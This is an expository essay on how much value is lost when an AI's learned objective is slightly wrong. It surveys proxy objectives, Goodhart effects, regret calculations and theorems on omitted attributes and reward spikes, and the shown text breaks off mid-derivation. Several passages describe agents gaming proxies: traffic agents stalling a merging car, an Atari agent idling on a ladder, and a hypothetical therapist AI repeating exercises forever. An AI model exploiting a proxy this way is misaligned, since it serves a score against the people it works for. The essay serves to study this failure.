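# Measuring how much value is lost when an AI's learned objective is slightly wrong

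## What is changed, what is optimized and what is measured

In machine learning, an objective is a rule that gives every outcome a score, and an optimizer is a procedure that searches for outcomes with high scores. Most modern AI systems are made by applying an optimizer to an objective. Since nobody has written down everything that people want from a capable system, developers use an approximation. For language models this is usually a reward model, a network trained on human judgments to score new outputs. For systems that write code it is often a set of unit tests. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that such tests are inherently incomplete, so a program can pass all of them and still be wrong.

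A learned objective can be very close to the intended one and still leave out one concern, or give one term half the weight it should have. People disagree about how much value this loses. The fragility thesis holds that strongly optimizing slightly wrong values leaves almost nothing of value. An engineer would instinctively expect a small loss, since a small error in a specification usually causes a small fault in the product. Much of the argument has relied on thought experiments, but actual experiments can measure the loss, at least in settings small enough for someone to know the right answer.

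### The experiment

An experimenter treats some objective as correct, deliberately changes one thing in it, runs an optimizer on the changed version, and scores the result with the original. The original, called the true objective, is a function that scores outcomes by what people would want on full consideration. The changed version is called the proxy objective, and it is the only one the optimizer uses.

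In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty proxies for simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward. In one of the traffic tasks, people want short commutes and the proxy rewards high average speed, which seems like a similar goal. Small networks learned to let a car merge from the ramp onto the highway. Larger networks learned to keep the car waiting on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down for it. This raised the average speed but made the average commute longer.

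Pan and colleagues could measure the damage because they had written the true reward themselves. No one has written such a function for human values as a whole, so the experimenter has to either ask people to judge the outcomes or use a gold reward model, which stands in for human judgment and makes true value easier to measure.

The loss also depends on the optimizer. Its feasible set is all the outcomes the system could bring about, and its optimization pressure is how hard it searches for outcomes that score well. Pan and colleagues varied the pressure by changing the size of the network, the length of training, and the precision of the agents' actions and observations. With language models, researchers often gauge pressure by the KL divergence, a measure of how far a trained model's output distribution has moved from its starting point. Beyond some pressure, the proxy score may keep rising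 while true value falls, a stage called overoptimization.

Shang and colleagues show that the same error can be harmful, harmless or even useful, depending on where training starts. They study policy gradient, the standard method, which tends to raise the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average. If the starting model almost never produces a certain output, a wrong score for that output makes almost no difference. If an output is mediocre but likely, scoring it too low can help, because training may otherwise stall around it for a very long time. Their proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients, so the details may not carry over to a full language model. Still, any estimate of the value lost to an error should state what the optimizer was and what it could reach.

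### Five kinds of error

An attribute is one thing people care about that enters the true objective, such as safety or variety. The simplest way to make an objective wrong is to leave out an attribute, as when parents tell a babysitter to keep the children happy and forget to mention bedtime. Removing an attribute on purpose while keeping the rest of the objective unchanged is called an ablation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a content-recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. They leave out community well-being because it is extremely hard to measure.

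A mis-weighted objective includes every term of the true objective but gives one of them the wrong importance. For example, a tenant might care about noise as much as rent but rank flats as if rent mattered ten times more. In the traffic simulations, the mis-weighted objective penalizes acceleration, a stand-in for carbon emissions, too lightly.

A proxy can also target the right thing but measure it wrongly, as when a school judges its pupils' education by their test scores. Substituting average speed for commute time is an error of this kind. Pan and colleagues call such errors "ontological", but they also apply the label to a COVID proxy that ignores political cost altogether, which is an ablation in the terms used here. Comparisons across papers should therefore be based on what the experimenters did to the objective, not on what they called it.

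A measurement can also cover too narrow a domain. For example, a host tidies only the rooms that guests will see, or a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The domain can be a range of conditions as well as a place. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes proxies that hold only under the conditions in which someone first observed them. Its example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can stand. Such a proxy looks fine until someone selects for extreme readings.

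The last kind is random noise, where the proxy equals the true value plus an unrelated error. A coach who picks the fastest of a hundred sprinters from one hand-timed race will select partly for speed and partly for timing errors. A related example, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with ability, and everything else that makes a good player acts as the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact measure. The harm depends on how often very large errors occur. According to the analysis in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), normally distributed errors do only mild harm, but if huge errors are more common than huge true values, a higher score among the top-scoring options goes with a lower true value.

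### A world with two attributes

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth gives a small example in which every quantity is exact. The world has two attributes, x and y, say happiness and beauty, and the true value of an outcome is x + y. Resources are limited, so the feasible outcomes are those with 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level to which it can fall, which is 0 for both. An extra unit of either attribute takes more resources the more of it there already is, so the best plan is an even split, with x and y both at about 3.32 and a true value of about 6.64.

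Now cut the weight on y by a fraction e, so that the proxy is x + (1 − e)y. The sums are easy if one thinks of 2^x and 2^y as spending out of a budget of 20. Maximizing the proxy divides the budget in the ratio of the weights, 1 to 1 − e, so 20/(2 − e) goes to x and the rest to y. The loss is then the true value of the best feasible outcome minus the true value of the outcome reached. This difference is the regret, and here it works out as

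log₂(1 + e²/(4(1 − e))).

The formula and the figures below are a fresh calculation from Neth's set-up; they do not appear in the paper.

| Change to the proxy | Outcome (x, y) | True value | Regret | Regret as share of best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3.32, 3.32) | 6.64 | 0 | 0% |
| Weight on y cut by 10% | (3.40, 3.24) | 6.64 | 0.004 | 0.06% |
| Cut by 25% | (3.51, 3.10) | 6.61 | 0.03 | 0.4% |
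| Cut by 50% | (3.74, 2.74) | 6.47 | 0.17 | 2.6% |
| Cut by 75% | (4.00, 2.00) | 6.00 | 0.64 | 9.7% |
| Cut by 90% | (4.18, 0.86) | 5.05 | 1.60 | 24% |
| y omitted, floor of 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | 2.40 | 36% |
| y omitted, floor of −10 | (4.32, −10) | −5.68 | 12.32 | 185% |

Giving beauty (y) half its proper weight is a large error by most people's standards, but it loses less than 3% of the best value. Omitting y entirely, a cut of 100%, loses about a third when y has a floor of 0. y reaches that floor once its weight is cut by 18/19, or about 95%, so any further cut changes nothing.

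The last row has the same proxy as the row above it but a different world. With the floor at −10, maximizing x alone lowers y by ten units to raise x by 0.07. No term in the proxy penalizes this trade.

An objective can also have a wrong sign. The undated note *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of a minus sign in front of the whole objective, a tiny edit that yields the worst outcome optimization can reach. In the two-attribute world with floors of 0, it gives x = y = 0 and a regret of 100%. A minus sign in front of y alone gives (4.25, 0), the same outcome as leaving y out of the objective, because leaving it out already drives y to its floor and the optimizer can't push it any lower.

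### Shapes of the loss

A loss curve plots regret against the size of the error or against optimization pressure. Much of the disagreement about fragility is about the shape of this curve.

For small cuts in the weight, regret in the two-attribute world is quadratic, at roughly 0.36e², so doubling the error makes regret about four times as large. This is because value is flat at its peak. Near the even split, giving up a little y gains almost exactly the same amount of x, so value falls noticeably only after a larger move along the frontier.

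If all we know about a proxy is that its score is never off by more than some amount ε, the guaranteed limit on regret grows in proportion to ε. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), a paper on learning from recorded data, proves that regret is at most the best true value minus the highest proxy score, plus the largest amount by which the proxy overrates any outcome. When no score is off by more than ε, each of those two parts is at most ε, so regret is at most 2ε.

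The theorem also helps to explain the bottom row of the table. With y omitted and a floor of −10, the limit is 6.64 − 4.32 + 10 = 12.32, which is exactly the regret. Here the optimizer chooses the outcome that the proxy overrates most. With a weight cut by half and floors of 0, the limit is 1.54, about nine times the actual regret of 0.17. The theorem therefore guarantees a maximum regret but doesn't predict the actual regret, which can be much lower when the errors are mild.

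The loss can also jump once and then stay constant. In Neth's second example, the frontier is straight, the budget allows x + y ≤ 5, and true value is x + 2y. With floors of 0, the best outcome puts everything into y, for a value of 10, so leaving x out of the proxy loses no value. Cutting the proxy's weight on y by up to one half also loses nothing. Just past one half, the whole budget switches to x and the value falls from 10 to 5, where it stays for any deeper cut. A tester who tried only cuts of 10%, 20% and 40% would find no loss and report that the objective was robust.

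The last case is unbounded collapse. If the proxy omits y on the earlier curved frontier, each further unit by which the floor is lowered reduces true value by very nearly one unit, without limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general result of this sort for any proxy that omits an attribute, under conditions on the true objective and the resources. Neth objects that real-world floors may not be low enough for the result to matter in practice.

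Regret can change with optimization pressure even when the world and the error stay fixed. Suppose the optimizer starts at (2, 2), with y omitted and a floor of 0, and uses up the spare resources before taking any from y. True value rises from 4 to 6 as x rises to 4. After that, raising x further takes resources from y, and true value falls to 4.25. The proxy score rises throughout. An experimenter who stopped early would correctly judge the proxy a success by the true objective.

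### Compared with what?

The percentages in the table deserve some suspicion. They take a value of zero as their reference point, and zero is arbitrary: add 10 to the value of every outcome, which changes nobody's preferences, and the 36% loss becomes 14%. Retained value avoids this. It is the share of the possible gain over a stated baseline that survives when the optimizer maximizes the proxy, or

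(value reached − baseline value) / (best value − baseline value).

Adding a constant or changing the unit doesn't affect this ratio, but somebody has to choose the baseline, and that choice can change the conclusion. With y omitted and a floor of 0, the outcome is worth 4.25. For this same objective, error and outcome, retained value varies widely with the baseline. If the world started at (2, 2), worth 4, the possible gain was 2.64 and the actual gain is 0.25, so about 9% of the possible gain is retained. If the world started at (3, 3), worth 6, optimization has made things worse, and retained value is about −272%. Measured from (0, 0), retained value is 64%.

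The effect also occurs without omissions. Cutting a weight by 75% retains 76% of the possible gain when the world starts at (2, 2), but none when it starts at (3, 3). A world that is already in good condition has little to gain from an optimizer, so even a modest regret can cancel the whole gain.

Neth gives the two comparisons different names. "Ideal proxy loss" is the shortfall from the best feasible outcome, which is regret. "Actual proxy loss" is the shortfall from the starting state, and it can be negative, as it is for a start at (2, 2). Someone deciding whether to switch a system on should care about the actual loss. Developers can use the ideal loss to judge how much a better objective would be worth to them.

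*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses a stricter sort of baseline. It defines the contemporary value as what people would get from the best policy that contains no information about the environment or about what people want. An example is a robot with an untrained network, which falls over and lies there. The primordial value is what people would get from a very capable agent that optimizes an objective unrelated to theirs. In the situations the paper considers, the primordial value is much lower, because an agent needs competence to change the world for the worse. The paper calls performance catastrophic when it drops below a threshold somewhere between the two values.

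In the small world, for example, suppose that the contemporary value is 6, from a start at (3, 3), and that an unrelated objective would use up the whole budget on things nobody wants, leaving x and y at their floors of 0. Omitting y from the objective then gives a value of 4.25, which is below the contemporary value but much closer to it than to 0. Whether that counts as a catastrophe depends on where the threshold is set between 0 and 6. If the floor of y is −10 and that of x is still 0, an unrelated objective would lower the value to −10, and omitting y alone lowers it to −5.68.

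There are three competing views of what such measurements would show for real objectives and powerful optimizers. The collapse view is that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would destroy all of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* puts it this way: "A single blow and all value shatters." The proportion view is that small changes to an objective usually have small effects, and that sudden disasters come from special cases, such as a flipped sign or an objective with no lower bound. The third view is that the question has no answer until somebody specifies how to measure the distance between two objectives, because an error that is tiny on one scale may be enormous on another.

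## The view that a small error destroys most of the value

The collapse view goes back to Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which makes a broad claim and a narrow one. The broad claim is that the future will be nearly worthless unless whatever shapes it has inherited human values in reliable detail. Yudkowsky's usual counterexample is a machine that values only paperclips and fills the universe with them. The narrow claim is that an objective could match human values in almost every respect, lack one dimension, and still produce a worthless future.

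The broad claim could be true even if the narrow one is false. A paperclip maximizer's objective shares no terms with ours, so its bad results aren't evidence about an objective that is missing only one of our terms. Ablation experiments provide evidence only about the narrow claim.

Yudkowsky supports the narrow claim with three imagined minds. The first has nearly everything people value except boredom, the wish not to keep doing the same thing. It finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. The second pursues the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has helped a friend without helping anyone. The third values everything people value except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries but no conscious being exists to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he is unsure whether this third mind is possible.

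Yudkowsky argues that a dislike of repetition is not part of intelligence, so a very intelligent system might still do something this dull. He says an efficient agent explores just enough to find a good option and then sticks with it. He considers the human desire for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution, and thinks a system without it would have no reason to acquire it.

In all three examples, the loss depends on how attributes combine. In the two-attribute world, true value was happiness plus beauty. Omitting beauty from the proxy, with a floor of 0, lost 36% of the best value, because the happiness still counted. Suppose value is happiness *times* beauty instead. The best outcome is still the even split, now worth about 11.0. An optimizer that ignores beauty still ends at (4.25, 0), but that outcome is now worth nothing, so the loss rises from 36% to 100%. Yudkowsky's claim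 about consciousness has this multiplicative form, since he holds that no number of discoveries makes up for the absence of anyone to experience them.

The essay claims that more than one attribute works this way, not that all of them do. Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most likely candidates. Losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value, but an alien species that had evolved just these few might be worth befriending. This view is milder than the thesis's reputation, since it implies severe losses from errors along a few dimensions and considerable tolerance for errors along the others.

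A more precise version of the thesis applies to any two value systems, not only human ones. If they differ slightly, a future optimized very hard for one will usually be worth little by the standards of the other. The usual argument for this depends on how strong the optimization is. Among the options that a person or a company can reach today, those that are good by one objective are mostly good by a similar one. A much stronger optimizer searches a much larger space, where this may no longer be true. The best outcome by one objective may then be no better by the other than an outcome picked at random, and most people place no value on a random arrangement of matter.

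The thesis has exceptions when stated this generally. Someone who wants the world to contain at least one good library would lose little if an optimizer built as many good libraries as it could. The thesis also applies to differences between people, whose values are never quite identical, and it would be surprising if one person's ideal future were worthless to their neighbor. Its defenders therefore have to show which errors destroy most of the value and in what kind of world, and several theorems now try to do this.

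### Why an omitted attribute falls to its floor

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe the world as a list of attributes. Raising any attribute increases true value but uses limited resources, which forces trade-offs. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the others. Their first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on an outcome, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that outcome.

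The proof is short. Suppose a factory's optimizer has settled on a plan using a proxy that includes output but not workers' rest, and the plan gives workers more than the minimum rest. Cutting their rest slightly would leave the proxy score unchanged but free some resources, because every attribute requires them. Using those resources to increase output would raise the proxy score, so the optimizer hadn't found its best plan. The same argument applies to any plan that gives workers more than the minimum rest.

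This doesn't yet show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that if people care little about the omitted attribute, the best outcome might also have it at its minimum.

Their second theorem shows that the loss has no limit if, for every level of value u, the outcomes that fit the budget and are worth at least u form a compact set. A compact set includes its own edges and does not extend to infinity. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any one direction either breaks the budget or makes things bad. The condition typically holds because of diminishing returns. Under some technical assumptions, it is enough that the value gained per unit of cost shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows.

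To see why compactness leads to unlimited loss, let u be any level of value, however low. Compactness guarantees that some outcome has the highest proxy score among the feasible outcomes worth at least u. Reducing the omitted attribute slightly from its level in that outcome frees resources to increase an included one. If the floor is low enough to allow this, the new outcome is feasible and has a higher proxy score. But the old outcome had the highest score of any feasible outcome worth at least u, so the new one must be worth less than u. An optimizer that keeps raising the proxy score therefore ends up below u. Since u can be any number, a low enough floor makes the loss arbitrarily large.

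The loss depends heavily on the floors, the lowest values the attributes can take, as the paper's content-recommendation example shows. True value there is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome has 5 of each, for a total of 20. In the paper's simulation, optimizing any two of the four raises true value at first but eventually pushes it below its starting level. With floors of 0, this report calculates that true value would end at about 14.1, which is 29% below the best value. If only well-being were omitted, it would end at 17.3, a loss of 13%.

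These losses are serious but not a collapse, and lowering the floors wouldn't change them. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing well-being below 0 would use up budget instead of freeing it, and the optimizer would stop at 0. The theorem assumes that cost always rises with each attribute, but squared costs rise only above 0.

Unlimited loss also requires that nobody corrects the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimizer must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, then with a suitable proxy, every gain in score is also a gain in true value. People can also do well by replacing the proxy at regular intervals, as long as the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to keep up. Neth doubts this helps much in practice. To choose the next proxy, people would have to know how much each attribute currently matters, and they usually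 leave attributes out because they can't measure them.

### Is compactness the right condition?

Neth also argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies do harm.

Compactness is too weak a condition to guarantee a loss because it ignores the floors. The two-attribute world satisfies compactness, yet maximizing happiness alone from (2, 2) leaves it slightly better off.

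The compactness condition is too strong because it excludes every true objective that has a limit to how bad things can get. If u is set below that limit, every outcome is worth at least u, so the set that has to be compact is everything within the budget. With the floors ignored, that set extends downward without limit, so it isn't compact. Neth's example passes x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, so the best outcome and the optimizer's choice stay the same, but compactness fails.

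The same example shows that value can collapse even when there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get. On the squeezed scale, the best outcome is worth 0.999. With a floor of 0, omitting y lowers that to 0.986, a loss of about 1%, compared with 36% for the plain sum. With a floor of −10, omitting y lowers it to 0.003, a loss of nearly all the value. These figures are again a fresh calculation. Whether the result counts as a collapse depends on how far down the curve the floor lies and on which of the two scales describes what people care about, which can't be determined from the ranking alone.

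Neth proposes two conditions to replace compactness. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible outcome has at least one omitted attribute above its floor. The optimizer must then miss the best outcome, because it drives all the omitted attributes to their floors. Actual Balance holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible outcome with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Optimizing the proxy then eventually makes the world worse than it was.

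In the two-attribute world, the best feasible outcome with y at 0 is worse than (3, 3) but better than (2, 2), so Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) and fails for a start at (2, 2). Neth gives the everyday example of a university department that maximizes its publication count. Its papers have some significance today, and if that fell to the minimum, no number of extra papers would make up for the loss.

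Actual Balance seems to me the most plausible of these conditions, since most things people care about are above their minimum and people would miss them. However, it guarantees only some harm in the long run, and that harm could be slight. The fragility thesis also requires that outcomes with the attribute at its minimum be worth almost nothing. No theorem about optimizers can establish that, because it is a claim about what people value.

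### A spike that tests miss

Leaving out an attribute is a fairly crude mistake that a developer might hope to catch by testing. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study agents whose objectives have passed a test of similarity to the true one. They call a proxy catastrophic if expected true value falls to the lowest level possible in the agent's world as optimization pressure grows without limit. The definition is demanding because this must happen for every optimizer and every starting distribution.

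The simplest case has a finite number of outcomes, each with a value between 0 and 1. The test limits the share of outcomes on which the proxy and the true objective disagree. If no outcome is worth exactly 1, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test that tolerates even one disagreement. For example, suppose an agent controls two railway switches at a junction, which gives four possible settings. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains collide. The proxy gives the first three settings the correct values but scores the collision at 1, so the agent chooses the collision even though the proxy is right about three quarters of the outcomes.

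The problem gets worse as the world grows. Twenty switches have more than a million settings, and the test would have to rule out an error on every one. The test is easier if people regard some settings as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy then has to underrate all of them as well as overrate the worst setting. Otherwise, some optimizer could land on a perfect setting. Cross and colleagues point out that a proxy with fewer errors can still lead to a bad outcome with some optimizers.

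Their second result is about continuous worlds, where nobody can check every outcome. The test draws outcomes from some distribution and requires large disagreements between the proxy and the true objective to be rare. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass any such test, however strict. They build the proxy by copying the true objective, adding a thin spike that rises to the maximum score at the outcome with the lowest true value, and adjusting the rest so that nothing else scores as high. The spike can be thin enough to satisfy any limit on how often large disagreements occur, but a strong enough optimizer will still choose the outcome at its peak.

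If the spike covers a thousandth of the outcomes, a tester who draws a hundred at random has about a 90% chance of missing it. In a world with ten dimensions, a spike a tenth as wide as the world in each direction takes up one ten-billionth of the volume. A guarantee that the proxy is close to correct for every outcome would rule out the spike, but a sample can't provide one.

Cross and colleagues say they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. They describe the spiked proxy as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training might produce. Simplicity alone can't determine that distribution, because how simple a function is depends on the language used to write it, and the choice of language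 can make any given function as probable or improbable as one likes.

The result also relies on unlimited optimization. By definition, the optimizers in the paper concentrate all their probability on the top-scoring outcomes as their power grows. An optimizer that improves outcomes in small steps might never find the spike, because the outcomes around it are among the worst and small steps lead away from them. I think the theorem is a strong argument against certifying an objective by sampling, but weak evidence that a trained objective contains such a spike.

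### All the right attributes, traded off wrongly

Cross and colleagues then consider a proxy objective that includes every attribute and counts more of each as better, so it can only be wrong about how to trade them off. The value lost depends on the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible outcomes at which raising one attribute means lowering another, because an optimizer with such a proxy always ends up there. For a bounded feasible set, they prove that some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on the frontier.

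Their example is a restaurant agent whose objective depends on the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. It can buy cheap ingredients and serve many poor meals, or buy expensive ones and serve fewer good meals. At one end of the frontier, it serves as many meals as possible and customer satisfaction is zero. An objective can value both meals and satisfaction and still have its maximum at that point.

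In the two-attribute world with floors of 0, the worst points on the frontier are its two ends, each worth 4.25, so wrong trade-offs can lose up to 36% of the best value, the same as omitting an attribute. They can't lose everything, because the worst outcome, (0, 0), is not on the frontier. A total loss is possible only if the feasible set contains an outcome that is neither better than any other on every attribute nor worse than any other on every attribute, with ties allowed. A diamond-shaped set has such outcomes at its corners, but Cross and colleagues regard shapes like this as unnatural.

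This theorem's main weakness as support for the fragility thesis is that it puts no limit on how wrong the trade-offs can be. It identifies the most damage that bad trade-offs can do, but leaves open how much slightly bad ones do. The restaurant's proxy could give an extra meal a thousand times too much weight and still count as including both attributes. In the two-attribute world, the optimizer reaches the end of the frontier only when the weight on y is about 95% too low.

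### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies an error that can be disastrous even when it is small. People often choose things for what they lead to. For example, someone who dislikes the taste of vegetables may still pick them over ice cream for their health. An assistant that watches this choice may conclude that the person enjoys vegetables, and reward itself for serving them.

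The example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to a second state, the means, which has a reward of −1, but each attempt succeeds only with a small probability. The means leads to a third state, the end, which has a large reward M, and from the end the agent returns to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or at the means indefinitely.

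Take M = 20 and a 1-in-30 chance of leaving the common state. An agent that always moves spends 30 steps on average in the common state, then one at the means and one at the end. Its true reward averages (20 − 1)/32, or about 0.59 per step, and no other policy does better. Now suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the means a reward of 1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
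|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/32 ≈ 0.59 | 21/32 ≈ 0.66 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |

The best policy under the proxy is to stop at the means forever, which is the worst policy under the true reward. If the baseline is an agent that never leaves the common state, retained value is about −168%.

A lemma in the extended version of the paper, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), gives the exact proxy reward for the means at which the policy switches. With these numbers, the threshold is 20/31, or about 0.65. Regret is zero below it and 1.59 everywhere above it. The threshold also depends on the chance of leaving the common state. If that chance is 1 in 15, the threshold is 1.25, so a reward of 1 for the means does no harm.

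The paper's main theorem concerns a more systematic error, where the proxy is a blend of the true reward and the long-run value of being in each state. The means has a low reward but a high long-run value, because it leads to the end. With M = 20 and a 1-in-30 chance, a blend with about 9% long-run value is enough to make the agent stop at the means. With M = 1,000 and a 1-in-1,000 chance, about 0.2% is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed amount of blending, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible policy once M is large enough and the chance is small enough.

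The error in the worked example is small compared with individual rewards but large compared with the differences between policies. The reward for the means has to be wrong by about 1.65, which is small next to M = 20, but true reward per step ranges only from −1 to 0.59 across all policies. An agent that stays at the means collects the error at every step, so the proxy reward for that policy is too high by about 1.65 per step, slightly more than the 1.59 that is lost.

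Unlike the spike, this error could plausibly arise in training. A common method of reward learning shows people pairs of short clips of behavior and assumes that they choose based only on the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip leads. If the clips are single steps and the data are unlimited, the method learns the long-run value instead of the reward. In the three-state world with a 1-in-30 chance, the agent then stops at the means whenever M is above about 1.04. The proof assumes that people judge long-run value perfectly, which overstates their ability. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

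This view has some sign of support in practice. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and get a key, but it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Its proxy rewards getting a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, which is a normal early step in treatment. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the therapist maximizes the proxy by repeating the early step forever.

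The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect, but haven't proved, that similar trouble arises wherever the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some unrewarding state on the way to them is easy to occupy. Many worthwhile goals are like this, since one can cure a patient or finish a building only once. However, a provider who saw a therapist stuck on one-minute exercises would presumably fix it.

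### What an ablation experiment should find

If the collapse view is right, an objective should have at least one attribute whose removal leaves little retained value under strong optimization, and perhaps a negative amount. Yudkowsky's list has three leading candidates for such an attribute. An experimenter would have to remove attributes one at a time and look at each result separately, because an average over all of them could hide a collapse.

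The loss curve should have a step as the error grows, like the one at a blend of about 9% in the three-state world. The theorems give little information about where the step would fall for a real objective, so the experiment needs to test many sizes of error, including very small ones.

The drop in value should also grow with optimization pressure, because a stronger optimizer reduces the missing attribute further, until it reaches its minimum. Cross and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which pick from a top fraction of the options instead of the single best. The spike result also suggests that disasters may be rare among proxies that look equally good in testing. If so, the worst of many training runs would be more informative than the typical one.

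The view would be hard to defend if experimenters removed each attribute from the objective in turn, optimized as hard as they could, and found that people still judged most of the possible gain to remain. It would also be hard to defend if the loss leveled off early as optimization increased, with the omitted attributes already at their minimum values and the outcome still worth having.

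## The view that losses stay in proportion to the error

On the proportion view, a slightly wrong objective usually leads to a slightly worse outcome. This view is consistent with every theorem in the previous section. Those theorems describe omitted attributes, hidden spikes and rewards that an agent can collect forever, and the disagreement is about how often real errors take these forms. The case for the view starts with a guarantee about objectives that are never far off.

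### A limit on the loss

Suppose an agent acts over many steps and gets a true reward between 0 and 1 at each one. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Now suppose the agent perfectly maximizes a proxy reward that never differs from the true reward by more than e. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak prove in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) that this agent loses at most 2e/(1 − γ).

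The proof starts by bounding the error in any fixed plan's total reward. After discounting, the proxy reward is off by at most e at the first step, γe at the second, γ²e at the third and so on, so the total is off by at most D = e/(1 − γ). The best plan's proxy total is therefore at most D below its true total. The agent chose the plan with the highest proxy total, so its plan's proxy total is at least as high as the best plan's. The true total of the agent's plan is at most D below its proxy total, and so at most 2D, or 2e/(1 − γ), below the best plan's true total.

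The limit of 2e/(1 − γ) is the smallest that holds in every case. Suppose one action is always worth 1, another is always worth 1 − 2e, and the proxy scores both at 1 − e. The proxy is never off by more than e, but an agent that maximizes it could choose either action. If the agent always takes the worse one, it loses 2e at every step, for a total discounted loss of exactly 2e/(1 − γ).

With e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. Raising γ to 0.999 raises the maximum loss to 20 and the possible total to 1,000, so the share is still 2%. Random errors don't cancel out, because an agent tends to pick the actions that the proxy overrates. In a two-action example with random errors of size e, Tětek and colleagues find an expected loss of e/(2(1 − γ)), a quarter of the worst case.

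Mistaken beliefs can cause much greater losses than a mistaken reward of the same size, because errors about risk compound over time, while errors about reward only add up. In an adaptation of another of their examples, a climber picks one of two routes each day and gets a reward of 1 for every day without a fatal fall. One route is safe and the other has a 2% risk of a fall, but the climber believes that both have a 1% risk. With γ = 0.99, always taking the risky route loses about two thirds of the possible total reward, although each belief is off by only one percentage point.

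The guarantee assumes a perfect optimizer. Tětek and colleagues also consider agents that can rewrite themselves. If such an agent maximizes a slightly wrong objective perfectly, its performance doesn't get worse over time, because it has no reason to change itself in ways that serve that objective less well. But if the agent makes small mistakes in its choices, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially over time. Discounting makes a distant loss look tiny today, so a choice that ruins the distant future can count as a small mistake. With a permitted mistake of 0.01 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the worst case is a total loss after about 900 steps. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would do this badly.

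### Why the proxy has to be accurate everywhere

The proof depends only on how far the proxy underrates the best plan and how far it overrates the plan the agent chose. But nobody knows either plan in advance, so the guarantee requires a bound on the error in every situation that any plan could lead to. This condition is very demanding, and a proxy that is correct almost everywhere still fails it if it has a thin spike of large error.

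*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) considers agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It gives a limit on the loss that depends on an average error rather than a maximum. Half the weight in that average goes to the situations that the finished agent visits, so a developer would have to know how the agent will behave before checking whether its estimates are accurate enough.

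An agent may plan badly even if its reward function is correct in every real situation. In Talvitie's example, a spaceship shoots at targets in a simple video game. The agent's model of the game is slightly flawed, so when it plans ahead it predicts pictures that could never occur in the game. A reward function that scores every real picture correctly could still give these impossible pictures arbitrary scores. In Talvitie's experiments, planning could fail catastrophically even with a perfect reward function.

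A loss can also be small relative to the range of rewards and still be the largest possible in that environment. In the three-state world from the previous section, the proxy was wrong about a single reward by about 10% of the range, so the guarantee limits the loss to about 19% of the range per step. The actual loss was less than 8%, well within that limit, but it was the full difference between the best policy and the worst.

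### Why value is flat near its peak

When the errors are in the weights, actual losses are often far below the limit. In the two-attribute world, cutting the weight on beauty by 10% lost less than a thousandth of the best possible value.

Let t measure how far an outcome lies from the best one along the frontier. If value changes smoothly and the best outcome isn't at a corner, true value at t is about ½ht² below its peak, where h is the curvature. Changing a weight by e tilts the proxy by ge, where g measures how strongly that weight affects the slope. The optimizer moves until the curvature balances the tilt, at t = ge/h. Substituting this into ½ht² gives a regret of about

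g²e²/(2h).

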